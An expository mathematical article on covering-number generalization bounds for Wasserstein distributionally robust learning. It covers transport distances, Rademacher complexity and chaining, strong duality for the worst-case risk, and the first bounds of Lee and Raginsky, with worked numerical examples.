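# Covering-number generalization bounds for Wasserstein distributionally robust learning

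## Risk, perturbation budgets and covering numbers

Wasserstein distributionally robust learning trains a predictive model against a neighbourhood of data distributions instead of only the one that produced the training examples. The neighbourhood contains every distribution that an adversary could reach by moving probability mass at most a fixed distance on average. A learner has only a finite sample, so it can compute the worst case around that sample but not around the population. A generalization bound limits the difference between these two worst cases. A covering-number bound depends on the richness of the set of candidate models, measured as the smallest number of functions needed to approximate all of them to a given accuracy.

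Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, studied the problem because of domain drift, where a model is used on data from a slightly different source than its training data, for instance because a sensor has drifted. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, studied it to protect neural networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered almost imperceptibly to make a network misclassify them.

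### Risk and the generalization gap

An example $z = (x, y)$ consists of an input $x$ and a label $y$. Every hypothesis has a loss function $f(z)$, such as the squared error $(y - h(x))^2$ of a predictor $h$. The loss class $F$ collects these functions, one for each hypothesis, and the standard theory assumes that their values lie between 0 and some number $M$. Write $P$ for the unknown data distribution and $P_n$ for the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/n$ on each of $n$ training examples drawn independently from $P$. The expected risk and the empirical risk of $f$ are

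$$R(P,f) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\, f(z), \qquad R(P_n,f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i),$$

and the generalization gap is the difference between them.

For a single hypothesis $f$ fixed before the data arrive, Hoeffding's inequality gives $R(P,f) - R(P_n,f) \le M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. But a learner picks its hypothesis using the data, usually by minimising the empirical risk, and the chosen hypothesis may have a low training loss by chance. The theory therefore bounds the gap for all hypotheses in $F$ at once. A bound on the excess risk (the risk of the learned hypothesis minus the lowest risk in the class) then follows with little extra work, because the learned hypothesis has an empirical risk no higher than that of the best hypothesis in the class.

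### Moving mass and moving single points

To say that two distributions are close, one needs a distance between distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) pictures them as two piles of sand. A transport plan, or coupling, is an instruction for turning one pile into the other: for each origin it fixes what share of the sand goes to each destination. Formally it is a joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs $(z, z')$ whose first member follows $P$ and whose second follows $Q$. With a metric $d$ on examples and an exponent $p \ge 1$, the Wasserstein distance is

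$$W_p(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\left(\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\; d(z,z')^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$ contains every $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q) \le \rho$, and the distributional worst-case risk is the largest expected loss over that ball:

$$R_\rho(P,f) = \sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\rho} R(Q,f).$$

At $\rho = 0$ it is the ordinary risk.

Other notions of closeness give different adversaries. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common alternative, is infinite when $Q$ puts mass where the reference distribution has none. Around an empirical distribution, an adversary with a Kullback-Leibler budget can therefore only reweight the training examples. A Wasserstein adversary can move them to places where no example has appeared, and Sinha and colleagues value this ability.

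The choice of metric also determines whether the adversary can change labels. Sinha and colleagues assign an infinite transport cost to changing a label, so only inputs move. One of the metrics in Lee and Raginsky adds 1 to the distance when the labels differ, so a $W_1$ radius of 0.1 lets the adversary flip a tenth of the labels. Sinha and colleagues also state their budget as a transport cost, typically an average squared distance, so a budget of 0.01 in their notation corresponds to a radius $\rho = 0.1$ here.

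Most work on adversarial examples uses a pointwise budget instead. The adversary may move each input by at most $\varepsilon$ in some $\ell_r$ norm (the Euclidean norm for $r = 2$, the largest change in any coordinate for $r = \infty$), and the pointwise adversarial risk is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\; \sup_{\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon} f(x',y).$$

Here, moving one input less does not allow another to move further, but under a Wasserstein budget it does. The table shows how much this matters for 100 equally weighted points and a budget of 0.1. It gives the size of four possible moves, measured in the three ways. A move is within budget when its entry is at most 0.1.

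| Move | Average distance ($W_1$) | Root of average squared distance ($W_2$) | Largest distance (pointwise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten points by 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| One point by 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| One point by 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

So under $W_1$, the adversary can move every point by 0.1, ten points by 1, or a single point by 10. Under $W_2$, it can move every point by 0.1 or one point by 1. Under a pointwise budget of 0.1, no point can move farther than 0.1. The entries are transport costs of particular plans, so the true distance is smaller if a plan with a lower cost leads to the same final arrangement. In general, the adversary can move a share $s$ of the mass a distance $\rho/s^{1/p}$ if it leaves the rest in place. The mass at a point can be split, so $s$ need not correspond to a whole number of points.

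The effect on a classifier can be large. Suppose all 100 points lie at distance 0.5 from the decision boundary, on the correct side, and that a point pushed onto the boundary counts as an error. A pointwise adversary with budget 0.1 causes no errors. A $W_1$ adversary with the same budget can move 20 points to the boundary, and a $W_2$ adversary can move 4, since $100 \times 0.1^2 = 4 \times 0.5^2$. The share of points moved is $0.2^p$, which shrinks quickly as $p$ grows. Moving every point by at most $\rho$ shifts the distribution by at most $\rho$ in any $W_p$, so with the same metric on inputs, the pointwise risk at $\varepsilon = \rho$ cannot exceed the distributional risk. As $p$ goes to infinity, $W_p$ increases to $W_\infty$, which measures only the largest displacement, and under $W_\infty$ the two risks are equal.

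A neighbouring literature applies the Wasserstein distance to individual images rather than to data distributions. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) measures a perturbation by how much pixel mass it moves within an image and how far, so shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a small change even though many pixel values change a lot. The adversary still has a separate budget for every image, so it is pointwise and is not constrained by a Wasserstein ball around the data distribution.

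### Covering numbers

If a class $F$ had only $N$ members, one could bound the ordinary gap for all of them by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each with failure probability $\delta/N$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every gap would then be at most $M\sqrt{\log(N/\delta)/(2n)}$. Most useful classes are infinite, but many of their members are nearly identical. The covering number $N(F,u)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every member of $F$ lies within $u$ of one of them. Unless stated otherwise, distance is measured in the sup norm, $\|f-g\|_\infty = \sup_z |f(z)-g(z)|$, which is the largest difference anywhere in the space of examples.

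The standard example is a class with $d$ real parameters. Let the parameter vector $w$ range over the unit ball in $d$ dimensions, and pick as many points in the ball as possible with every two more than $u$ apart. Each point of the ball is then within $u$ of a chosen one, since otherwise there would be room for another. The balls of radius $u/2$ around the chosen points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+u/2$. Comparing volumes, there are at most $(1+2/u)^d$ of them, which is no more than $(3/u)^d$ for $u \le 1$. If changing $w$ by some amount changes the loss by at most $D$ times that amount, whatever the example, the cover carries over from parameters to functions:

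$$N(F,u) \le \left(\frac{3D}{u}\right)^d \quad\text{for } 0 < u < D.$$

With $d = 10$, $D = 1$ and $u = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $30^{10}$, about $6 \times 10^{14}$, but only its logarithm, about 34, enters the bounds. Lee and Raginsky use this estimate for a single-neuron network, $f(x,y) = (y - s(w\cdot x))^2$, where $D$ depends on the size of the inputs and labels and on the size and slope of the nonlinearity $s$. Nine years later, *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) still uses a unit ball of parameters as its worked example.

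A cover at one scale already gives a bound. Replacing $f$ by its nearest neighbour in the cover changes the expected risk and the empirical risk by at most $u$ each, so every gap in $F$ is at most $2u + M\sqrt{\log(N(F,u)/\delta)/(2n)}$. With $u = D/\sqrt{n}$ in the parametric example, the bound is of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. The factor $\log n$ comes from using a single scale, and a sharper argument removes it.

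### From random signs to the standard bound

The sharper argument begins with symmetrisation. Draw a second, imaginary sample $z_1',\dots,z_n'$ from $P$. The expected risk is the average loss on this second sample in expectation, so the largest gap in the class is, on average, no larger than the largest difference between the losses on the two samples. Swapping $z_i$ with $z_i'$ leaves the joint distribution unchanged and flips the sign of $f(z_i') - f(z_i)$. One may therefore multiply each difference by a fair random sign $\sigma_i = \pm 1$, and then split the sum in two. The result is

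$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in F}\big(R(P,f)-R(P_n,f)\big) \le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_n(F), \qquad \mathfrak{R}_n(F) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in F}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(z_i).$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n(F)$ measures how well, on average, the loss class $F$ fits random noise (*Concave Certificates*, 2026). It is zero for a class with one member. If a class is rich enough to match any pattern of signs, its complexity stays high however large the sample grows, and low training loss then carries little information.

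Covering numbers enter through chaining, a technique that goes back to Dudley's 1967 work on Gaussian processes. The distance between two functions is the root mean square of their difference on the sample. Let $c$ be the largest distance of any $f$ in $F$ from the zero function. Chaining uses covers at the scales $c/2, c/4, c/8$ and so on, and reaches each $f$ by a chain that starts at zero and passes through the function nearest to $f$ in each successive cover.

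At scale $u_j = c/2^j$, a link of the chain has length at most $3u_j$, and there are at most $N(F,u_j)^2$ different links. Massart's lemma bounds the expected maximum of finitely many random-sign averages: for $K$ functions of length at most $r$ it is at most $r\sqrt{2\log K/n}$. Each scale thus contributes at most $6u_j\sqrt{\log N(F,u_j)/n}$. Since $u_j$ is twice the distance to the next scale, the contributions add up to no more than an integral:

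$$\mathfrak{R}_n(F) \le \frac{12}{\sqrt{n}}\,C(F), \qquad C(F) = \int_0^\infty \sqrt{\log N(F,u)}\,du.$$

$C(F)$ is Dudley's entropy integral. The distance between two functions on the sample never exceeds their distance in the sup norm, so covering numbers in the sup norm are at least as large as those on the sample and can be used as upper bounds for them.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) checks both halves of this argument in the proof assistant Lean, with the same constants 2 and 12. Its version of the integral stops at a small scale $\epsilon$ and adds $4\epsilon$ to the bound.

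What remains is to pass from the average to a statement about the sample at hand. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most $M/n$, and McDiarmid's inequality turns this stability into concentration. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $f$ in $F$,

$$R(P,f) \le R(P_n,f) + \frac{24\,C(F)}{\sqrt{n}} + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the ordinary, non-robust bound of order $C(F)/\sqrt{n}$, the natural baseline for the robust bounds. For the $d$-parameter class, Lee and Raginsky compute $C(F) \le \tfrac{3}{2}D\sqrt{d}$, so the gap is of order $D\sqrt{d/n}$, without the extra logarithmic factor.

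The constants are large. With $d = 10$ and $D = M = 1$, the middle term is about $114/\sqrt{n}$. It stays above 1, the largest possible loss, until $n$ reaches roughly 13,000, and falls to 0.1 only at about 1.3 million examples. Such bounds are far more informative about rates (how the gap depends on $n$, on the class and, later, on the radius) than about the error of any particular model.

The integral can also diverge. If $\log N(F,u)$ grows like $u^{-q}$ as $u$ shrinks, $C(F)$ is finite only for $q < 2$. The class of all 1-Lipschitz functions on a $d$-dimensional cube has $q = d$, so its $C(F)$ is infinite when $d \geq 2$. We can avoid this by cutting the integral off at a small scale $u_0$ and adding a term of order $u_0$ to the bound, as *The Rate of Convergence of Empirical (p,q)-Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2026) does. For $q > 2$ the best cut-off gives a rate of $n^{-1/q}$, which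 is very slow when $q$ is large.

### Why shifted data calls for the sup norm

Covers on the sample are enough for the ordinary bound and are often much smaller, but they can fail completely for a robust bound. Lee and Raginsky give an example on the interval $[0, 2]$, with $P$ uniform on $[0, 1]$. One hypothesis has loss $f_0 = 1$ everywhere, and the other has loss $f_1 = 0$ below 1 and a large loss $\alpha$ from 1 onwards. No training example falls where $f_1 = \alpha$, so ordinary training always returns $f_1$.

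Let $\alpha = 100$ and give a $W_1$ adversary the radius $\rho = 0.005$. The adversary can move all the mass between 0.9 and 1 to the point 1, since this is a tenth of the mass and it moves 0.05 on average. The worst-case risk of $f_1$ then rises from 0 to 10, while that of $f_0$ stays at 1. A learner that minimises the worst-case risk around the sample usually avoids $f_1$, because it evaluates $f_1$ beyond the data. It picks $f_1$ only if every training example lies at or below 0.5, which for ten examples happens about once in a thousand samples.

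The function $f_1$ and the zero function agree on every sample that $P$ can produce, so a cover measured on the sample does not distinguish them, even though their worst-case risks differ by 10. Rademacher complexity has the same limitation, since Lee and Raginsky can increase $\alpha$ arbitrarily without changing the Rademacher complexity of the class.

Distance in the sup norm does not have this problem. If $\|f-g\|_\infty \le u$, then $R(Q,f)$ and $R(Q,g)$ differ by at most $u$ under every distribution $Q$, including whichever one the adversary prefers, and so

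$$|R_\rho(P,f) - R_\rho(P,g)| \le \|f-g\|_\infty.$$

The supremum has to run over the whole space because, with finite $p$, the adversary can move a small enough share of the mass arbitrarily far. Against a pointwise adversary, only the values of $f$ within $\varepsilon$ of the data matter, so a cover over that region would be enough.

How restrictive the stronger norm is depends on the class. It makes no difference in the $d$-parameter example, because the constant $D$ already holds for every possible example, though this requires bounded inputs and labels. For richer classes, requiring a finite entropy integral in the sup norm is a real restriction. The guarantee that Le and Malick published in 2024, as *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) restates it, still assumes this. Lee and Raginsky also had a more practical reason for choosing that integral. Duality turns the worst case over distributions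 into an average of a modified loss, and a sup-norm cover of the original losses, combined with a cover of an interval of values for the multiplier on transport cost, gives a cover of the modified losses.

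## Duality for the worst case over a Wasserstein ball, 2015 to 2017

The first finite-sample guarantee for Wasserstein robust learning did not use covering numbers. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, made the radius so large that the ball around the training sample contains the data distribution $P$ with high probability. When it does, $P$ is one of the distributions over which the worst case ranges, so

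$$R(P,f)\le R_\rho(P_n,f)\quad\text{for every } f.$$

A learner can compute the worst-case risk around the sample, which is then an upper bound on the true risk of whatever hypothesis the learner picks. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) calls such a bound exact because it has no extra term for sampling error. A Kullback-Leibler ball could not give the bound this way, because it contains only reweightings of the training examples and so never contains a $P$ that has a density.

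### How large the ball has to be

The required radius depends on how far $P_n$ typically lies from $P$. As Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, showed, the expected $W_1$ distance between the two in $d \ge 3$ dimensions is at most a constant times $n^{-1/d}$, provided that $P$ has enough finite moments. They also bounded the probability of larger deviations, and from that bound Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derived a radius that fails to capture $P$ with probability at most $\delta$. For $d \ge 3$ and $n$ large enough, it is

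$$\rho_n = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\, n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on the tails of $P$, which must decay exponentially. Bounded data always meet this condition. Halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data. This factor is about a thousand in 10 dimensions, and it has 237 digits for 28-by-28-pixel images ($d = 784$).

A sharper analysis would not remove the problem, because the distance is this large for some distributions. Fournier and Guillin take $P$ uniform on a cube and divide the cube into about $n$ equal cells, whose sides are proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. A fixed share of the cells (about 37% on average) contains no training example. In each empty cell, a fixed part of the mass is at least a constant times $n^{-1/d}$ away from every example, and any transport plan must move it at least that far. Suppose we draw a million examples from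 the unit cube in 10 dimensions. Balls of radius 0.2 around them cover at most 26% of the cube, so at least 74% of the mass is more than 0.2 away from the nearest example. The $W_1$ distance between $P$ and $P_n$ therefore exceeds 0.14, and any ball around $P_n$ that contains $P$ must have a radius larger than 0.14.

The requirement is so demanding because, by the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, $W_1(P,P_n)$ equals the largest gap between expected and empirical risk over all 1-Lipschitz functions. A radius large enough to include $P$ in the ball therefore bounds the gap for every function in that class at once, and the covering numbers of the class already led to the rate $n^{-1/d}$ for $d > 2$. A learner with ten parameters uses only a tiny part of the class, and its own gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

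Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn considered the radius too conservative. The constants make the ball larger than necessary, and the worst-case risk may exceed the true risk even when $P$ lies outside the ball. The formula also does not depend on the particular training data. They recommended choosing the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation, although the containment argument does not cover a smaller radius chosen that way. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023) points out that balls defined by another distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, need a radius of only order $1/\sqrt n$. Later work showed that radii of this order can suffice for Wasserstein balls too.

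There was also a second reason to look for a different argument. The 2015 guarantee concerns the risk under $P$, and the ball serves only to absorb sampling error. For Lee and Raginsky, who had domain drift in mind, the radius $\rho$ describes how far the data may move, so it should stay fixed as the sample grows. One can still use containment here. If $W_p(P,P_n) \le \rho_n$, the triangle inequality gives

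$$R_\rho(P,f)\le R_{\rho+\rho_n}(P_n,f).$$

But in the ten-dimensional example, guarding against a drift of 0.02 would require training with a radius of more than 0.16, most of it due to sampling error. The alternative is to use the same $\rho$ for $P$ and $P_n$ and bound the difference between $R_\rho(P,f)$ and $R_\rho(P_n,f)$ directly. This requires a formula for the worst-case risk that doesn't involve a search over distributions.

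### The dual formula

Strong duality provides it. For every $\rho > 0$,

$$R_\rho(P,f)=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)\Big\},\qquad \varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{f(z')-\lambda\, d(z,z')^p\big\}.$$

The left-hand side is a maximum over an infinite-dimensional set of distributions, while the right-hand side is a minimum over a single number $\lambda$, the multiplier. The penalised loss $\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)$ is the highest value an adversary can achieve by moving an example from $z$, after subtracting $\lambda$ times the transport cost from the loss. Its expectation is taken under $P$ itself, so replacing $P$ by $P_n$ turns it into an average over the training examples.

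Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn had proved a version of the formula for $p = 1$, for balls around an empirical distribution and losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. A generalization proof also needs the formula for balls around the unknown distribution $P$. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) extended it to arbitrary reference distributions within days of each other. Gao and Kleywegt treat transport costs that are powers of a metric, while Blanchet and Murthy also allow more general costs.

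One direction takes three lines. Pick any $Q$ in the ball and a transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ with average cost at most $\rho^p$. By the definition of the penalised loss, every pair $(z,z')$ satisfies

$$f(z')\le \varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)+\lambda\, d(z,z')^p.$$

Averaging over the transport plan gives $R(Q,f)\le \mathbb{E}_P\,\varphi_{\lambda,f}+\lambda\rho^p$ for every $Q$ in the ball and every $\lambda\ge 0$. Each $\lambda$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, and minimizing the right-hand side over $\lambda$ gives the tightest of these bounds.

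The other direction says that the best of these upper bounds is tight. The shortest proof came later, from Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Let $v(t)$ be the largest risk that the adversary can cause with a cost budget of $t=\rho^p$. This function is concave. If one plan costs $t_1$ and another costs $t_2$, the adversary can toss a coin for each bit of mass to decide which plan to follow, and both the cost and the resulting risk are then the averages of the two. A concave function has a supporting line at every $t>0$, meaning a line that touches the graph there and lies on or above it everywhere else. The lowest line of slope $\lambda$ that stays above the graph has intercept $\sup_s\{v(s)-\lambda s\}$, and so

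$$v(t)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda t+\sup_{s\ge 0}\{v(s)-\lambda s\}\Big\}.$$

The intercept is the most that an adversary can gain with no budget limit, after subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost. Without a shared budget, the adversary can pick the best destination for each $z$ separately, so the intercept becomes $\mathbb{E}_P\,\varphi_{\lambda,f}$. Zhang and colleagues show that this exchange of supremum and expectation is valid if and only if a measurability condition holds.

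Gao and Kleywegt instead construct the adversary's distribution. For $\lambda$ slightly above its optimal value, sending each point to its best destination uses at most the transport budget, and for $\lambda$ slightly below, it uses at least the budget (up to a small error). Mixing the two plans uses the budget exactly and gives an expected loss arbitrarily close to the dual value. When the ball is centered on the empirical distribution of $n$ training examples and a worst-case distribution exists, one exists with at most $n+1$ points. It moves each example as a whole, except that it may split one between two destinations.

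### When the formula holds

Both 2016 papers assume that the loss is upper semicontinuous, which means that wherever it jumps, it takes the higher value at the jump. The duality formula holds without this assumption under the weaker condition of Zhang and colleagues, but the worst-case risk may then fail to approach the ordinary risk as $\rho$ shrinks to 0. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example on $[0,1]$. Let $P$ put all its mass at 0, and let the loss be 0 at that point and 1 everywhere else. The sample distribution is then identical to $P$, and the true risk is 0, but the worst-case risk is 1 for any positive radius because the adversary can move all the mass slightly away from 0. For upper semicontinuous losses that do not grow too fast, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization*, prove that the worst-case risk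 around the sample falls to the ordinary risk on the sample as the radius shrinks to 0.

The growth of the loss matters because the adversary can move a small amount of mass very far. Suppose $f(z)=z^2$ on the real line, $p=1$, and all the mass is at 0. Moving a share $\rho/t$ of the mass to the point $t$ gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance $\rho$ with risk $\rho t$, which grows without bound as $t$ increases. The dual value is also infinite, because $z^2-\lambda|z|$ is unbounded above for every $\lambda$. With $p=2$, the Wasserstein constraint uses squared distance, which grows as fast as the loss, and the worst-case risk is $\rho^2$. The covering-number theory avoids this problem by assuming that losses lie between 0 and $M$.

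For $p=\infty$, Gao and colleagues instead give the dual as the pointwise risk, $\mathbb{E}_P \sup\{f(z'): d(z,z')\le\rho\}$, which needs no multiplier because the distance limit $\rho$ applies to each point separately.

### The multiplier as a price

The optimal $\lambda$ is the slope of $v$ at $t=\rho^p$, the rate at which the worst-case risk rises as the transport budget grows. Blanchet and Murthy distinguish two cases. If the optimal $\lambda$ is positive, a worst-case plan uses the entire budget and moves mass only to points that maximise $f(z')-\lambda\, d(z,z')^p$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to points that maximise $f$, so the worst-case risk equals the maximum of $f$.

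For a Lipschitz loss and $p=1$, one choice of $\lambda$ gives a simple bound immediately. Suppose $|f(z)-f(z')|\le L\,d(z,z')$ for all $z$ and $z'$, and set $\lambda=L$. Moving a point a distance $d$ then gains at most $Ld$ and costs exactly $Ld$, so staying put is optimal and $\varphi_{L,f}=f$. The dual formula gives

$$R_\rho(P,f)\le R(P,f)+L\rho.$$

The bound holds for every $p\ge1$ because $W_1\le W_p$, so the $W_p$ ball lies inside the $W_1$ ball of the same radius. Gao (2020) notes in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that, for $p=1$, the bound is an equality when the data space is unbounded and the loss reaches its steepest slope at infinity.

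The constant $L$ depends on the metric, including how much distance a label change adds. Lee and Raginsky work this out for the hinge loss $\max\{0,1-y\,h(x)\}$ with labels $\pm1$, where changing a label adds 1 to the distance. If $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L_0$ and $|h|\le B$, then $L=\max\{2B,L_0\}$ suffices. With $B=3$, $L_0=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the label term $2B$ determines the constant, so $L=6$ and the bound adds 0.6 to the ordinary risk. This estimate is somewhat loose, since changing a label changes the loss by at most 4, and using 4 in place of 6 reduces the added term to 0.4.

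The Lipschitz bound also limits the excess distributional risk of an ordinary learner, which minimises training loss. If the hypothesis it selects is $L$-Lipschitz, this excess is at most the hypothesis's ordinary excess risk plus $L\rho$. That may be good enough when $\rho$ is small and there are few examples. But the $L\rho$ term does not shrink with more data, so the learner has to minimise the worst-case risk itself to make the excess vanish.

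### Two hypotheses, two adversaries

Lee and Raginsky's pair of hypotheses shows what happens when a loss has no Lipschitz constant. Here $P$ is still uniform on $[0,1]$ and $f_0=1$ everywhere, but $f_1$ jumps from 0 to 10 at the point 1, instead of from 0 to 100.

A $W_1$ adversary with radius $\rho=0.02$ maximizes the risk of $f_1$ by moving the mass closest to 1 onto the point 1. Moving all the mass within a distance $m$ shifts the distribution by a $W_1$ distance of $\int_0^m s\,ds=m^2/2$, which equals 0.02 when $m=0.2$. A fifth of the mass then incurs a loss of 10, so the distributional risk of $f_1$ is 2.0.

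The dual formula gives the same number. For a point at distance $s$ below 1, the penalised loss is $10-\lambda s$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For $\lambda\ge10$ its expectation is $50/\lambda$, so

$$R_{0.02}(P,f_1)=\min_{\lambda}\left\{0.02\,\lambda+\frac{50}{\lambda}\right\}.$$

The minimum is at $\lambda=50$, where both terms equal 1. At this $\lambda$, moving a point to 1 is worthwhile if the point is less than $10/50=0.2$ away, and these are exactly the points that the adversary moved. Multiplying $\lambda$ by a small increase in $\rho$ also approximates the resulting increase in risk. Raising $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.021 should add about $50\times0.001=0.05$, and the exact increase is 0.049.

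A pointwise adversary with $\varepsilon=0.02$ can move only the points in $[0.98,1]$ to 1, so the pointwise risk of $f_1$ is 0.2. The risk of $f_0$ is 1 under any adversary, so the hypothesis with the lower risk differs between the two models. Other orders $p$ fall between these two cases. The share of mass that reaches 1 is $\big((p+1)\rho^p\big)^{1/(p+1)}$, which gives the following values for $\rho=0.02$.

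| Adversary | Share of mass moved to 1 | Risk of $f_1$ | Hypothesis with the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | 0.200 | 2.00 | $f_0$ |
| $W_2$ | 0.106 | 1.06 | $f_0$ |
| $W_3$ | 0.075 | 0.75 | $f_1$ |
| Pointwise | 0.020 | 0.20 | $f_1$ |

The choice of $p$ alone can therefore change which hypothesis counts as robust. The $W_1$ risk at $\rho=0.02$ also equals the pointwise risk at $\varepsilon=0.2$, even though $\varepsilon$ is ten times $\rho$. This equality is an instance of a result by Blanchet and Murthy on worst-case probabilities. Under a continuity condition, the largest probability that a distribution in the ball can assign to a closed set equals the probability under $P$ of that set together with every point whose transport cost to it is at most $1/\lambda$. Here the loss is 10 times the indicator of $[1,2]$, so the threshold is $10/\lambda$.

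With a finite sample, the adversary may have to split an example. For ten training examples at 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 and a $W_1$ radius of 0.03, moving the nearest example to 1 uses 0.005 of the radius, and moving the next uses 0.015. The remaining 0.01 is enough to move 40% of the third example, which needs 0.025 to move in full. The worst-case risk of $f_1$ around this sample is therefore 2.4, and the worst-case distribution has eleven distinct pieces of mass, as the result of Gao and Kleywegt allows. The optimal multiplier is $10/0.25=40$, the value at which the increase in loss from moving the third example equals the penalty for moving it.

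The multiplier behaves very differently when the budget becomes small. For $\rho \le 0.5$ the $W_1$ risk of $f_1$ is $10\sqrt{2\rho}$, and its slope, the optimal multiplier, is

$$\lambda=\frac{10}{\sqrt{2\rho}}.$$

At $\rho=0.0002$ the risk has dropped to 0.2, but $\lambda$ has risen to 500. At $\rho=0.000002$, $\lambda$ is 5,000, and it grows without limit as $\rho$ goes to zero. This happens because the loss jumps at 1. However small the adversary's budget, some mass lies so close to 1 that a tiny move raises its loss by 10.

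For $p=1$, replacing the jump with a steep ramp removes this effect. If $f_1$ rises linearly from 0 at 0.99 to 10 at 1, its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. The optimal multiplier cannot exceed 1,000, because at $\lambda=1{,}000$ the adversary already gains nothing by moving, and a larger $\lambda$ only increases the term $\lambda\rho$. For $p=2$ a ramp is not enough, because a squared distance barely penalises short moves. For the linear loss $f(z)=Lz$ on the real line, the penalised loss is $f(z)+L^2/(4\lambda)$ and the optimal multiplier is $L/(2\rho)$, which grows without limit as $\rho$ shrinks to 0. A generalization proof based on duality has to control the penalised losses for every multiplier that might be optimal, so it needs a way to bound that range.

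## The first covering-number bounds, 2017 to 2018

Lee and Raginsky bounded the difference between $R_\rho(P,f)$ and $R_\rho(P_n,f)$ at a fixed radius. They assumed that the space of examples has a finite diameter $\mathrm{diam}(Z)$, the largest distance between any two examples, and that every loss is upper semicontinuous and lies between 0 and $M$. The learner picks the hypothesis $\hat f$ that minimises $R_\rho(P_n,f)$ over the class $F$. The excess distributional risk is $R_\rho(P,\hat f)-R_\rho(P,f^*)$, where $f^*$ minimises $R_\rho(P,f)$ over $F$ and can be found only by someone who knows $P$.

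### From worst cases to averages

Since $\hat f$ does at least as well as $f^*$ on the sample, the excess is at most

$$\big[R_\rho(P,\hat f)-R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)\big]+\big[R_\rho(P_n,f^*)-R_\rho(P,f^*)\big].$$

Strong duality removes the adversary from both brackets. Let $\hat\lambda$ be the optimal multiplier for $\hat f$ on the sample, so that $R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)$ equals $\hat\lambda\rho^p$ plus the average penalised loss. Under $P$ the best multiplier may be a different one, but every multiplier gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, and $\hat\lambda$ is no exception. The terms $\hat\lambda\rho^p$ cancel, which leaves

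$$R_\rho(P,\hat f)-R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\varphi_{\hat\lambda,\hat f}-\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\,\varphi_{\hat\lambda,\hat f}.$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary generalization gap. The penalised loss also stays between 0 and $M$. It is at least $f(z)\ge 0$ because the adversary can leave the example in place, and at most $M$ because $f$ never exceeds $M$.

The bracket with $f^*$ is easier to bound. Neither $f^*$ nor its optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ under $P$ depends on the training data, so the same cancellation leaves the gap of a single fixed function, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds by $M\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. Hoeffding's inequality can't be applied this way to the bracket with $\hat f$, because $\hat f$ and $\hat\lambda$ both depend on the data. The proof has to control the gap simultaneously for the penalised losses $\varphi_{\lambda,f}$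 with every $f$ in $F$ and every value of $\lambda$ that $\hat\lambda$ might take.

### One multiplier at a time

Suppose first that $\lambda$ is fixed. If $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $u$ everywhere, then $f(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')^p$ and $g(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')^p$ differ by at most $u$ at every destination $z'$, and so do their largest values. A sup-norm cover of $F$ therefore gives a cover of the penalised losses at the same scale, whatever $\lambda$ is. The standard bound carries over with its constants unchanged. With probability at least $1-e^{-2t^2}$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

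$$R_\rho(P,f)\le\lambda\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\varphi_{\lambda,f}+\frac{24\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{Mt}{\sqrt n}.$$

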